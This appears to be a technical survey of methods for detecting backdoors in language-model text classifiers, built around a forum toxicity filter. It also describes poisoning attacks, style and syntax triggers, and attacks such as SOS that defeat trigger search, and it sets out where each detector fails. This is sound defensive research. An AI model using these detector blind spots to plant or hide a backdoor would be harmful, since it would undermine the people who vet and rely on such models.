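BBCaL, a method published in 2024, is designed for classifiers that return a label without a probability. It makes progressively altered versions of the input, called counterfactuals, and checks how consistently the classifier labels them.

BBCaL did badly as a baseline in Liu and Zou's tests of classifiers built from the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In many of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, its ROC-AUC was between 0.075 and 0.58, and more than 99% of triggered inputs got past it with the target label. A ROC-AUC of 0.075 means that the score separated triggered from clean inputs well but ranked the clean ones as more suspicious. Reversing the ranking would help in that case, but a deployer has no triggered examples and so could not tell that it was needed.

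Label-only scores also make it hard to choose a cut-off. With ten altered versions, the share that keep the original label can take only eleven values. If 30% of clean inputs keep their label all ten times, the deployer can flag all of that 30% or none of it, but not exactly 5% of clean inputs. Liu and Zou aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, but such ties often reduced BBCaL's actual rate to zero, so it flagged almost nothing. Their comparison supports a rival detector that uses the model's written explanations. BBCaL might do better on the smaller classifiers common in earlier research.

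### Costs and blind spots

The methods differ widely in the access they need and the work they add to each input.

| Method | Access to the model | Use of the clean sample | Classifier runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | Replacement words and threshold | *N* + 1, often 21 |
| RAP | Weights to tune the word, then probabilities | Tuning and threshold, using texts with the protected label | 2 |
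| DAN | Internal vectors | Class averages, covariance and threshold | 1 |
| Gradients and attention | Gradients and attention weights | Threshold | 1 plus a gradient computation, and another run if flagged |
| BBCaL | Labels | Threshold | One for the input and one for each altered version |

For a forum with 100,000 comments a day, STRIP with 20 copies would require 2.1 million classifier runs, RAP at most 200,000 and DAN 100,000. The time per comment can grow more slowly than the number of runs. Gao and colleagues measured an increase from 12 to 49 milliseconds per film review with 20 copies, and from 84 to 118 milliseconds per complaint.

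Chen and colleagues ran four of the defences against six attacks on BERT, all of which used inserted words or sentences as triggers. The table shows the average share of triggered texts that the defences missed, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Dataset | Average length | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 19 words | 77% | 40% | 9% | 0.5% |
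| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 230 words | 27% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Tweets | 17 words | 37% | 68% | 19% | 9% |

Short texts are a particular problem for STRIP. Replacing 5% of a 17-word tweet changes about one word, while replacing 70% leaves five of the original words and will usually remove a one-word trigger. STRIP's results also varied widely by attack. It caught every long film review with a RIPPLES trigger. But it missed every triggered text in all three datasets when the attacker used layer-wise poisoning, which trains the backdoor into the earlier layers as well as the last.

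DAN had the best average on all three datasets, but it still missed 30% of tweets with an embedding-poisoning trigger. In one test on tweets, its false positive rate reached 7.7%, above the intended 5%. On the forum, that difference would hold up as many as 2,700 more clean comments a day.

Triggers that spread over several words are harder to detect. On short film reviews, Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed trigger sentence against RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same general type as BERT. RAP missed 94% of the triggered texts on RoBERTa and 76% on DeBERTa, while DAN missed 4% on RoBERTa and 45% on DeBERTa. When the trigger was a single rare word planted by ordinary data poisoning, both methods missed less than 0.5% on either model. When the attacker planted a single rare word in DeBERTa by embedding poisoning, RAP missed 25% and DAN missed 4.5%.

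When STRIP replaces a word in the middle of a trigger sentence, the sentence may no longer activate the backdoor. In four of Yang and colleagues' five datasets, STRIP worked best against sentence triggers when it replaced only 5% of the words. The gradient-and-attention score looks for one dominant token, so it may miss a trigger whose influence is spread across ten words. Das and colleagues tested the score only on rare words and word substitutions.

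None of the experiments described here with STRIP, RAP, DAN or the gradient-and-attention score used a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. Yang and colleagues argue that RAP's reasoning also covers dynamic triggers, because the model still learns to respond to the trigger whatever its wording, but they left testing this to future work. Gao and colleagues left open the case of a trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes. STRIP depends on the trigger overriding any surrounding text, and replacement words from another class could deactivate a class-specific trigger.

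## Reconstructing a trigger made of words

Trigger inversion checks the model itself before deployment, whereas the perturbation tests examine each input at run time. It searches for a short string that makes the model assign the same label to many clean texts when inserted into them. If inserting the same two words makes the model label nearly every abusive comment in the clean sample "acceptable", the deployer has good reason to suspect a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it needs much more computation than a statistical check of the weights.

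Because the target label is unknown, the deployer runs the search once for each label *y*. The aim is to find the string *t* with the lowest loss,

*L*(*t*, *y*) = average of −ln P(*y* | *x* with *t* inserted),

where the average covers the clean texts *x* that have some other label. If the string gives label *y* a probability of 98% in every text, the loss is 0.02. If the probability stays at 5%, the loss is 3.0.

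### Why trying every string fails

BERT's 30,522 tokens form about 9.3 × 10⁸ ordered pairs and 2.8 × 10¹³ ordered triples. If the deployer inserts each candidate trigger into 20 abusive comments and the classifier handles 10,000 comments a second, testing every token takes about a minute, every pair about 22 days and every triple about 1,800 years.

Testing single words by brute force is practical, and Kurita and colleagues proposed doing so in 2020. Guo, Wang and Cohn (2022), in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers*, object that this doesn't extend to multi-word triggers like "james bond", because there are too many combinations to try.

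For images, an optimiser avoids brute force by following the gradient, changing each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A token can't change slightly, because it enters the model as a whole number that selects a row of the embedding table. In BERT, for example, "way" is token 2,126, and there is no token 2,126.1. The optimiser can therefore compute a gradient for the embeddings but not for the token numbers.

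The deployer could optimise an embedding directly, but the result usually doesn't match any real word. Liu, Shen and colleagues show this in *PICCOLO* with a TrojAI sentiment classifier whose trigger was "immensity". An optimised embedding changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the real word nearest to it, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them.

### Swapping words with the gradient's help

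The gradient can still suggest which real word to try next. GRABBD, Guo and colleagues' method, starts with a random word in front of the clean texts. If that word has embedding *e* and the loss has gradient *g* there, replacing it with a word whose embedding is *e′* changes the loss by roughly

(*e′* − *e*) · *g*.

One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. GRABBD runs the classifier on the most promising candidates and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

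The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and words lie far apart, so the search often gets stuck on a mediocre word. GRABBD restarts many times from random words, and after each round it removes the words it has found. It looks for strings of one or two words, starting from the left word in some runs and the right word in others. Longer strings would cause more false alarms, because several negative words in front of a short positive review can legitimately make it negative.

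Guo and colleagues tested GRABBD on 53 backdoored and 11 clean classifiers, using 50 clean texts per label, and it detected 52 of the backdoored ones. When the trigger was "james bond", it recovered the exact phrase in 45% of cases, and the three best strings always contained at least one of the two words. In one news classifier, "jonathan bonds" also worked on 91% of texts, although it never appeared in the training data. In another case, the search found "ian fleming", the name of James Bond's creator, which had a success rate of 72%. Backdoor training had evidently affected phrases that BERT already associated with the trigger.

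The reported precision of 0.946 implies about three false alarms among only 11 clean models, a false positive rate of 27%. The clean classifiers of offensive tweets caused these false alarms. Adding two offensive words to almost any harmless tweet made them label it offensive, as they should. Anyone deploying a toxicity filter would face the same difficulty. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person read the ten best strings before deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

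### Training a generator to find the trigger

Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, trained a separate neural network to rewrite texts so that the classifier changes its answer. Their method needs no clean sample because it works on texts made of random words. It checks one source class and one target class as follows:

1. Generate texts of 15 random words from the classifier's vocabulary. Use 100,000 of them to teach the generator to reproduce its input, and have the classifier label another 5,000.
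2. Train the generator to rewrite texts from the source class so that the classifier assigns them to the target class.
3. Feed 1,000 new random texts to the generator and collect the words that it adds to each.
4. Insert each set of added words into 200 other random texts, and keep the sets that move at least 60% of them to the target class.
5. Compare the classifier's internal vectors for these sets with its vectors for 1,000 random phrases that also receive the target label. Flag the model if any set is an outlier.

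In the second step, the generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

1.0 × reconstruction + 0.5 × classification + 0.03 × diversity.

The reconstruction loss penalises unnecessary changes, and the classification loss penalises texts that keep their old label. The diversity loss is high when the generator makes a different edit to each text, so it favours a single edit that works on every text, as a trigger would. In a test on 50 backdoored models, the method missed 16 without the diversity loss. The generator gives the classifier a set of word probabilities at each position instead of a single word, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back to the generator.

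The outlier test is meant to screen out natural triggers. Azizi and colleagues expected the internal vector of a natural trigger to resemble those of ordinary phrases with the same label, and the vector of a planted trigger to differ from them.

The T-Miner evaluation used 1,100 models, 480 of them in the main detection test. T-Miner caught all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of the 240 clean ones. (The reported accuracy is 98.75%, but three mistakes in 480 would make it 99.4%.) All three false alarms came from restaurant-review classifiers, in which strings like "delicious gem phenomenal" acted as natural triggers.

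T-Miner often recovered only part of a trigger. Among the 60 models with a four-word trigger, it found one of the words in 41 models, two in 17, and three in 2, but never all four. Part of the trigger was enough because the generator added other words that helped move texts to the target class. For example, it recovered only "stuffed" from the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", but "goto stuffed wonderful" still moved 98% of the random texts to the target class.

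These results, which came from tests on LSTMs and a small transformer, do not carry over to fine-tuned language models. Liu and colleagues ran T-Miner on a sample of classifiers from TrojAI's sixth round, built on DistilBERT and GPT-2. It caught nine of 100 backdoored models and flagged five of 100 clean ones. On older-style networks from T-Miner's own line of research, it caught 56 of 64.

### Mixing all the tokens, then narrowing the mixture

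Another way around the gap between tokens is to let each position in the trigger hold a mixture of the whole vocabulary. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, developed this approach into a method known as DBS. The embedding at position *i* is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *e*ⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(*w*ᵢⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ᵢₖ/λ).

Here *e*ⱼ is the embedding of token *j*, and αᵢⱼ is its share of the mixture at position *i*. The shares at each position add up to 1. The optimiser can use gradient descent to adjust the scores *w* because they can take any value. The temperature λ controls how evenly the shares are spread. At a high temperature many tokens contribute, and at a very low temperature nearly all of the mixture comes from the token with the highest score.

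Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "the", "please" and "cf". For an abusive comment, the logit for acceptable minus the logit for toxic is −3, which gives acceptable a probability of 5%. Adding "the" leaves this difference unchanged, "please" raises it by 1 and "cf" raises it by 7, and a mixture of the words raises it by their weighted average. A mixture with equal shares raises it by 2.67, to −0.33, which gives acceptable a probability of 42%.

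Gradient descent with a step size of 1 changes each word's score by

(1 − P) × α × (effect of the word − average effect) / λ.

At λ = 1, the score for "cf" rises by 0.583 × 0.333 × 4.33 = 0.84. The score for "please" falls by 0.32, and the score for "the" falls by 0.52. The table shows the new shares and how they change when λ is halved twice with the scores held fixed.

| Stage | λ | "the" | "please" | "cf" | P(acceptable) |
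|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 42% |
| After one step | 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 84% |
| First halving | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 96% |
| Second halving | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98% |

The mixture is now almost pure "cf", and the pure word has a loss of 0.02. The deployer also has to search for a string that makes the classifier label acceptable comments as toxic. If such a comment starts with a difference of 3 in favour of acceptable, none of the three words helps, and the lowest loss is 3.05, for "the". The large gap between the two losses suggests that the target label is "acceptable".

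A real classifier doesn't respond to mixtures as neatly as the one in this example. It was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour between them is arbitrary. Suppose "the" lies at 0 on some axis and "please" at 2, and the classifier answers "acceptable" for anything near 1. An equal mixture of the two words lies at 1 and has a very low loss, even though neither word changes the label. Lowering the temperature forces the mixture towards 0 or 2, which raises the loss and exposes the false solution.

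Starting at a low temperature doesn't work either, because the search gets stuck at the first mediocre token. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, it halves the temperature λ. Otherwise it multiplies λ by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search continues from a different place. It accepts a result only when a single token fills each position and the loss is still below the bound. Shen and colleagues used ten positions and 200 optimisation passes.

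The reductions and increases in temperature both matter. On three sets of 40 models, DBS classified between 93% and 98% correctly. Without the reductions, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, because many clean models also appeared to have a trigger. Without the increases, it was 85% to 90%, because the search missed more real triggers.

The main test used TrojAI models from rounds 6 to 8. The paper's introduction gives their number as 1,584, but the sets it lists add up to 1,548. Only the 528 models from round 6 classify whole texts. The others label names within a text or find the answer to a question. The table gives the results on the round 6 test set, where guessing would be right half the time.

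| Method | How it searches | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Mixture with changing temperature | 95.4% | 202 |
| UAT | Gradient-guided swaps of real tokens | 85.4% | 251 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random changes and selection | 79.8% | 1,736 |
| ASCC | Mixture with a penalty for spreading out | 76.6% | 209 |
| T-Miner | Text generator | 52.0% | 3,076 |

Shen and colleagues ran the two slowest methods on only some of the models. On the other two tasks, DBS scored between 90.5% and 97.5%. Its lead over UAT shrank to two percentage points on the models that label names and grew to 12 on those that answer questions.

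They also tested DBS on 120 models with more elaborate attacks. One attack, SOS, trains the classifier to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger phrase, which removes the partial solutions that would otherwise lead the search to the trigger. The losses of backdoored and clean models were much closer together, and detection accuracy fell to 87.5%. That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off for these models after seeing their losses.

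### Searching for whole words and recognising part of a trigger

PICCOLO addresses two weaknesses of searching token by token. The first appears when a trigger word consists of several tokens. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues used GBDA, a token-level search, to look for three consecutive tokens, and it returned "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its ten most likely tokens at each position changed more than 70% of the labels, whereas the real trigger changed all of them.

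PICCOLO assigns a probability to each of 7,000 common words instead. It replaces the tokenizer and the table lookup with two matrix multiplications:

embeddings = *x* × *M*₁ × *M*₂.

Here *x* is the list of word probabilities, *M*₁ records the tokens in each word, and *M*₂ is the model's embedding table. PICCOLO gives every word seven token positions and fills the spare ones with a meaningless padding token. If *x* is 1 for "immensity" and 0 for every other word, the calculation returns the same embeddings as the original model, apart from the padding. When the optimiser raises the probability of "immensity", the weights of all three of its tokens increase together.

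The optimiser keeps each probability between 0 and 1 by writing it as (tanh *z* + 1)/2 and adjusting *z*. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 only once every 30 passes, which lets real trigger words gain more weight than they would if it rescaled on every pass. The loss mainly rewards the target label, and further terms favour using fewer words. An optional term penalises words that also change the answers of a known clean model.

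The other weakness appears with long triggers. One round 6 model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it changed many labels, but "discern", "belief" and "commentator" did together. PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th among its likely trigger words, and trying every three-word combination of the top 330 would take tens of millions of tests.

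PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, even if the word alone doesn't change the label. For each word it trains a simple linear classifier to tell, from the vector that the model uses to choose a label, whether the text contains the word. The weights θ of this classifier show which parts of the vector record the word's presence. PICCOLO then varies each number in the vector and measures how strongly the change affects the target label's logit relative to that of the original label. This gives an importance score for each part of the vector, and the test result is the dot product

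*d* = θ · importance.

With a vector of three numbers, importance scores of (10, 2, 1) and weights of (3, 0, 1) give 31, because the model records the word where it matters most, while weights of (0, 3, 1) give only 7. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, whereas the most likely word in a clean model that Liu and colleagues use for comparison scored at most 119.

The sensitivity test greatly increases the number of backdoored models PICCOLO catches. On the 480 test models in round 6, PICCOLO caught 213 of the 240 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 18 of the 240 clean ones. Without the sensitivity test, it caught 145 and wrongly flagged 16. Using single tokens instead of whole words lowered the number caught to 194 and raised the false alarms to 41.

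Across 3,839 models, including some that label names within a text, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was about 0.9. GBDA scored 0.70 and T-Miner 0.53. DBS was more accurate than PICCOLO on the round 6 test set, 95.4% against 90.7%, but Shen and colleagues did not run PICCOLO in their comparisons, and the two methods set their cut-offs differently. All six PICCOLO researchers also worked on DBS, so the comparison is not fully independent.

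PICCOLO can only find words on its list, and strings like "cf" may be missing from a list of common words. When the triggers were not on its 7,000-word list, it detected 53% to 58% of backdoored models. With a list of 21,000 words that included the triggers, it detected 85% to 87%. The researchers' graphics card did not have enough memory for a longer list.

### Turning a recovered trigger into a verdict

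Trigger inversion always returns the best string it finds, even for a clean model, so each method needs a rule for deciding whether that string is suspicious.

| Method | Clean texts | Rule for flagging the model |
|---|---|---|
| GRABBD | 50 per label | The gap score, explained below, is above 1 |
| T-Miner | None | A string moves at least 60% of random texts and has an unusual internal vector |
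| DBS | 20 per label | The best string's loss is below a cut-off learned from known models |
| PICCOLO | 20 per label | A likely word or pair changes more than 90% of labels, or a word's sensitivity score is above 170 |

GRABBD's gap score compares a single model's labels with each other. It is the median success rate of the ten best strings for the most suspicious label, minus the corresponding median for the other labels, plus the success rate of the best string overall. If the ten best strings for "acceptable" have a median of 95%, those for "toxic" have a median of 40%, and the best string succeeds every time, the gap is 0.55 + 1.00 = 1.55. A model with medians of 60% and 40% and a best string that works 70% of the time has a gap of 0.90.

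PICCOLO first searches for two unknown words and takes the 10 most likely candidates for each in a DistilBERT model, or the 20 most likely in a GPT model. It then inserts each candidate and every pair of candidates into the clean texts. If no word or pair changes more than 90% of the labels, PICCOLO moves to a second stage and calculates the sensitivity scores.

The cut-offs are a practical obstacle because they come from models that the researchers already knew to be clean or backdoored. Shen and colleagues set the loss cut-off for DBS using a quarter of the models in each training set, which was 12 models for the round 6 classifiers. They also used a known clean model during the search, so that words with an obvious positive or negative meaning wouldn't pass for triggers. Without such reference models, a deployer could train a few clean toxicity filters and measure their losses, but that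 requires labelled training data. PICCOLO's limit is fixed at 170, roughly the highest score that the researchers saw in clean models, and may not suit a different architecture or task.

Running time is less of an obstacle. PICCOLO took about five minutes for a DistilBERT classifier, six for BERT and nine for GPT. T-Miner took between 47 and 56 minutes on the same three. Azizi and colleagues measured 14 minutes on their smaller models, after 57 minutes of preparation reusable for models with the same vocabulary. A few minutes is acceptable for one download, but a repository that ran DBS on 1,000 new classifiers would need about 56 hours on one graphics card. The time grows with the number of labels, because each one needs its own search.

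### Backdoors planted before fine-tuning

Some deployers download a general pretrained model and train the classifier themselves. An attacker who publishes such a model can't build in a target label, because they don't know which labels deployers will define. They can instead train the model to produce one fixed output vector whenever the text contains the trigger. The deployer's classifier will assign that vector to some label, and the attacker can find out which by sending a few queries.

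Wei, Meng and colleagues found in *LMSanitator* that PICCOLO's search rarely settled on a solution for backdoors that make a pretrained model produce a fixed output vector. They expect the same of DBS because it searches in a similar way. Their method looks for the output vector instead of the trigger. It inserts adjustable embeddings into clean sentences and optimises them until the model produces an abnormal output. The embeddings don't have to correspond to real words, so the gaps between tokens don't hinder the search.

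LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 pretrained models, half of which were backdoored. It found 239 of the 252 backdoors in 42 models. Wei and colleagues also tried it on two models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face, each with six backdoors, and it found 11 of the 12.

Once the deployer knows the suspicious vectors, they can compare them with the model's output for each incoming comment. This works only if the pretrained model stays unchanged, as it does in prompt-tuning, where the user trains only a small set of extra parameters. Full fine-tuning changes the vectors, but it also tends to weaken the backdoor. In earlier research cited by Wei and colleagues, triggers became much less effective after fine-tuning on more than 32,000 examples.

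### Asking a language model to guess the trigger

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient-based search with a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The language model reads examples, proposes a pattern and adds it to other texts, then repeats the process using the suspect BERT classifier's response as feedback. In one case, the language model found "cf" in some film reviews and inserted it into a positive one, which changed the classifier's answer. The exchange used 3,607 tokens. Because the language model can rewrite texts freely, it can also propose a style or sentence structure as the pattern.

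The researchers used the recovered triggers to retrain the classifiers. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%, compared with 28% for the next best defence. Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points, but in one test with a sentence-structure trigger it dropped from 91% to 70%.

A deployer with only a checkpoint could not run this method as it stands, because it needs the poisoned training set to work out the target label and to give the language model its first examples. In the "cf" case, the language model had already seen a poisoned review containing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the language model could find a trigger from clean texts alone. They measured how well they could remove a backdoor but not how reliably they could tell backdoored models from clean ones, and they did not compare their method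 with PICCOLO or DBS.

### Long triggers, several triggers and single source classes

Most of TrojAI's triggers were short, but round 5 included meaningful sentences, some longer than 30 words. Round 6 used phrases of random words. Liu and colleagues report the share of backdoored models that PICCOLO detected in each round.

| Trigger | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single character | 96% | 93% |
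| Word | 83% | 90% |
| Phrase or sentence | 68% | 84% |

PICCOLO missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence about an "Outside Context Problem". A model may respond to a long, natural sentence as a whole without depending much on any one word, so even the sensitivity test has little to detect. GRABBD likewise caught only three of nine film-review classifiers whose triggers were sentences of six, nine or 14 words. It caught none of those with the nine-word trigger "I watched this movie at the best cinema nearby".

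Guo and colleagues argue that long triggers matter less because they are unlikely to appear in ordinary inputs. This is somewhat reassuring when an attacker has to wait for an innocent user to type the trigger, but an attacker on a forum can post a comment containing a trigger sentence of any length.

Several triggers in one model usually make detection easier, because the search only has to find one. PICCOLO caught 93% of the round 5 models with more than one trigger. In another test, T-Miner caught all 50 models, each of which had ten three-word triggers. GRABBD found every trigger in a news classifier that had a separate one for each of its eight labels. GRABBD's gap score could still work poorly on such a model, because it compares the most suspicious label with uninfected ones, and every label in the model is infected.

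A search that combines all the classes can miss a trigger that works on only one source class. Suppose a news classifier has four topics, and a trigger makes it label business stories as sport but doesn't affect world news or science. With 20 clean texts per topic, even the exact trigger changes the label of only 20 of the 60 texts that aren't about sport, far below PICCOLO's limit of 90%. The deployer has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which means 12 searches for four topics and 56 for eight. Shen and colleagues saved time on models with many labels by running a short search of 20 passes on every pair and continuing with the two most promising.

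T-Miner already searches one pair of classes at a time. Azizi and colleagues tested it on 40 backdoored restaurant-review classifiers with three classes. The triggers made the classifiers label negative reviews as positive but had no effect on neutral ones, and T-Miner detected all 40 backdoors. A filter with only two labels doesn't have this problem, because every text that could be switched to "acceptable" comes from the same class.

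## Detecting triggers that are a style or a sentence structure

Trigger inversion searches for one string *t* that triggers the backdoor when added to any text. An attacker with a dynamic trigger instead uses a program *g* to rewrite the whole comment *x* and sends the result, *g*(*x*). No single *t* makes "*x* plus *t*" equal *g*(*x*) for every *x*.

A toxicity filter with a style backdoor still catches abuse in ordinary English. To get an insult past the filter, an attacker rewrites it with a style-transfer model, such as one that produces biblical English, and the filter labels the result "acceptable". Two insults rewritten this way may share no distinctive word, and both read fluently.

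### Words that give a sentence structure away

Some dynamic triggers do leave recognisable words in the text. Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO, their word-level trigger search, on two attacks that they class as dynamic. Hidden Killer rewrites a sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause, turning "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Combination Lock replaces words with near-synonyms, so that "almost gags on its own gore" becomes "practically gags around its own gore".

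The models classified film reviews, offensive tweets or news.

| Trigger | Model | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | BERT | 57 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Sentence structure | LSTM | 58 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Word substitution | BERT, two sizes | 113 of 120 | 13 of 120 |

This is about as good as PICCOLO's results on ordinary words and phrases. In the sentence-structure test, six of its seven false alarms were on classifiers of offensive tweets, the task closest to the forum's filter. PICCOLO flagged six of the 40 clean models for that task.

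Liu and colleagues explain the result by counting phrases in the film-review training data before and after the attack.

| Phrase | Clean training set (6,921 texts) | Poisoned training set |
|---|---|---|
| "when you" | 3 | 120 |
| "when the" | 4 | 83 |
| "if it" | 3 | 76 |
| "when they" | 0 | 44 |
| All twelve phrases counted | 62 | 889 |

A model trained on the poisoned texts can learn to associate "when you" with the target label without learning anything about subordinate clauses. PICCOLO then finds those words as it would find any static trigger. It also found such words in models backdoored with word substitution. From eight of these models, it recovered 17 words that changed the label of every text in a test set, and these words were much more common in the poisoned training data than in the clean data.

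Word substitution is arguably not a fully dynamic trigger, because the substitutes come from a limited list. Sentence structure is harder to detect, but English has a limited number of ways to begin an "if" or "when" clause. A style could be harder still. A word search might find the "thou" and "thy" of biblical English, but a formal or poetic style may have no such markers. Liu and colleagues did not test a style-transfer trigger.

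### Making the search prefer fluent words

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, aim their method, SemInv, at triggers that preserve a text's fluency. It still searches for a fixed string, five tokens long, and inserts it into 20 clean texts. The new part is a penalty for strings that a language model finds improbable. The search minimises

inversion loss + 0.1 × (|*S*(*x* with *t*) − *S*(*x*)| + *S*(*t*)),

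where *S* is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the language model gives to the tokens. The first term in the brackets penalises a string that makes the surrounding text much more or less surprising, and the second penalises a string that is itself surprising.

The penalty helped with one TrojAI model whose real trigger was "tale". The ordinary search returned "marven", which pushed the model more strongly towards the target label, but the search with the penalty returned "tale".

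SemInv also has a second test for strings whose loss is too high to settle the matter. It inserts the string at the start, middle and end of the texts, tries it on texts with different labels, and shortens it by 20%, 40% and 60%. A planted trigger may work in only one position or on one label, so its success rate can vary much more than that of a string that happens to fool a clean model. SemInv records the largest gap *J* for each text and converts it to

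|*J* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the gaps from their own median. It flags the model if any text scores above 1.96.

Xie and colleagues justify this limit by saying that it gives less than a 5% chance of a false alarm when the values follow a normal distribution. This holds for a single value, but the rule uses the largest value in a list. Among 20 independent normal values, at least one lies beyond 1.96 about 64% of the time. We therefore have to judge the limit by how well it works on real models.

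SemInv correctly classified 94.2% of the models in TrojAI's round 6 test set, which has only static triggers. Xie and colleagues report that this beat both PICCOLO and DBS, but DBS's developers reported a slightly higher 95.4% on the same set.

To test SemInv on the stealthier attacks, including Hidden Killer and a synonym-substitution attack, the researchers trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT classifiers on long film reviews. SemInv did better than the earlier searches on most of these attacks. The researchers had also used 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models trained on the same reviews to choose which conditions to vary. If they used the same models for both, the results are probably optimistic.

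Even with the fluency penalty, SemInv can insert "when you" into a comment but can't rewrite the rest of the comment in a new structure or style. For longer triggers, Xie and colleagues observe that some of the trigger's tokens are often enough to activate the backdoor. A style without characteristic words has no such tokens, and they did not test a trigger of that kind.

### Changing the weights instead of the text

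Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, avoid searching for a trigger at all. They leave the texts as they are and make a small change to the suspect model's weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate target label, such as "acceptable", and a few reference texts that the model assigns to another label.
2. Adjust weights in the attention layers, within a fixed limit, until the model gives the reference texts the candidate label.
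3. Run the altered model on other texts that played no part in the adjustment.
4. Measure how consistently the adjustment moves these texts towards the candidate label.
5. Repeat for the other labels, and flag the model if the adjustment generalises unusually well for any of them.

Zeng and colleagues call the adjustment a "few-shot perturbation" because it relies on only a few examples. It should work mainly on the reference texts and similar ones in a clean model, but also on dissimilar texts in a backdoored model.

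The reason is that the backdoored model already contains a strong rule leading to the target label. Suppose, as a simplification, that a toxicity filter computes

logit for acceptable − logit for toxic = *c* + *k* × *s*,

where *c* depends on what the comment says and *s* measures how biblical its style is, from 0 to 1. In a backdoored filter, *k* might be 8. An ordinary abusive comment with *c* = −3 and *s* = 0 has a 5% probability of being acceptable, and the same comment in biblical English has a probability above 99%.

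Suppose a small weight change makes the filter compute *s* as 0.6 for every comment, whatever its style. The deployer has then switched on part of the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The difference rises from −3 to 1.8, and the probability of "acceptable" rises from 5% to 86%. This happens to every abusive comment with a similar *c*, including those the deployer didn't use for the adjustment.

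In a clean filter, style matters little, so *k* might be 0.5. The same weight change raises the difference only to −2.7, which gives "acceptable" a probability of 6%. The optimiser has to move the reference texts by exploiting something else, such as a few words they share, which won't affect most other comments.

Zeng and colleagues describe the same idea as a landscape, in which each position is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the probability of the target label. A model with a dynamic backdoor has higher peaks near its current position than a clean model does, and the adjustment moves the weights up to one of these peaks.

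The limit on the weight change is essential because an optimiser with enough freedom can make any model give any label to every text. For example, it could add 5 to the logit for "acceptable" in the final component, which would move all comments equally in a clean filter and a backdoored one. Keeping the change small and confining it to the attention layers rules out this solution.

### Measuring how far the change spreads

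The detection statistic is the entropy of the logit differences on the texts the deployer held back. The entropy is low when these differences are close together, which means the adjustment had a consistent effect, and high when the adjustment affected some texts much more than others.

An invented example with ten held-back comments shows the calculation. The table sorts their logit differences into ranges.

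| Range | Backdoored filter | Clean filter |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 to −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Entropy | 0.72 bits | 2.32 bits |

A threshold between the two values would separate these filters. Choosing a threshold for a real checkpoint is harder, because the entropy could also depend on the task, the architecture and the selected texts. A threshold that works for BERT film-review classifiers is useful to a forum only if clean toxicity filters have similar entropies.

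Unlike trigger inversion, the method doesn't produce a string that a person can read and test. If a forum's filter has suspiciously low entropy, the forum's operators know which label to worry about, but not which style or structure to look for. They could rewrite some abusive comments in several styles and see whether any rewrite changes the label, though a negative result would prove little.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three dynamic attacks, including ones that use style and sentence structure as triggers, with two types of transformer model and four classification tasks. They conclude that it detects these backdoors effectively, even when the attacker knows the method and tries to evade it. They also extended it to models that generate text.

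They then scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged one as likely to contain a dynamic backdoor. Their explanation of that model's behaviour is a hypothesis, since nobody has established that its maker planted anything. One flagged model out of 49 is also weak evidence, because a detector with a false positive rate of only 2% would flag at least one of 49 clean models about 63% of the time.

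### Whether the results conflict

In 2022, PICCOLO detected 57 of 60 BERT models with a sentence-structure trigger. This result makes it hard to accept Zeng and colleagues' claim that their method is the first to detect dynamic backdoors in transformer models. The claim is easier to defend for style triggers, which PICCOLO's developers didn't test.

*CLIBE* includes PICCOLO as a comparison, but judges whether PICCOLO has found a backdoor only by the success rate of the words it recovers. PICCOLO's own rule adds the sensitivity test, which accounted for about a third of its detections in TrojAI's round 6. Leaving this test out probably understates what PICCOLO can do, particularly for triggers that are only partly made of words.

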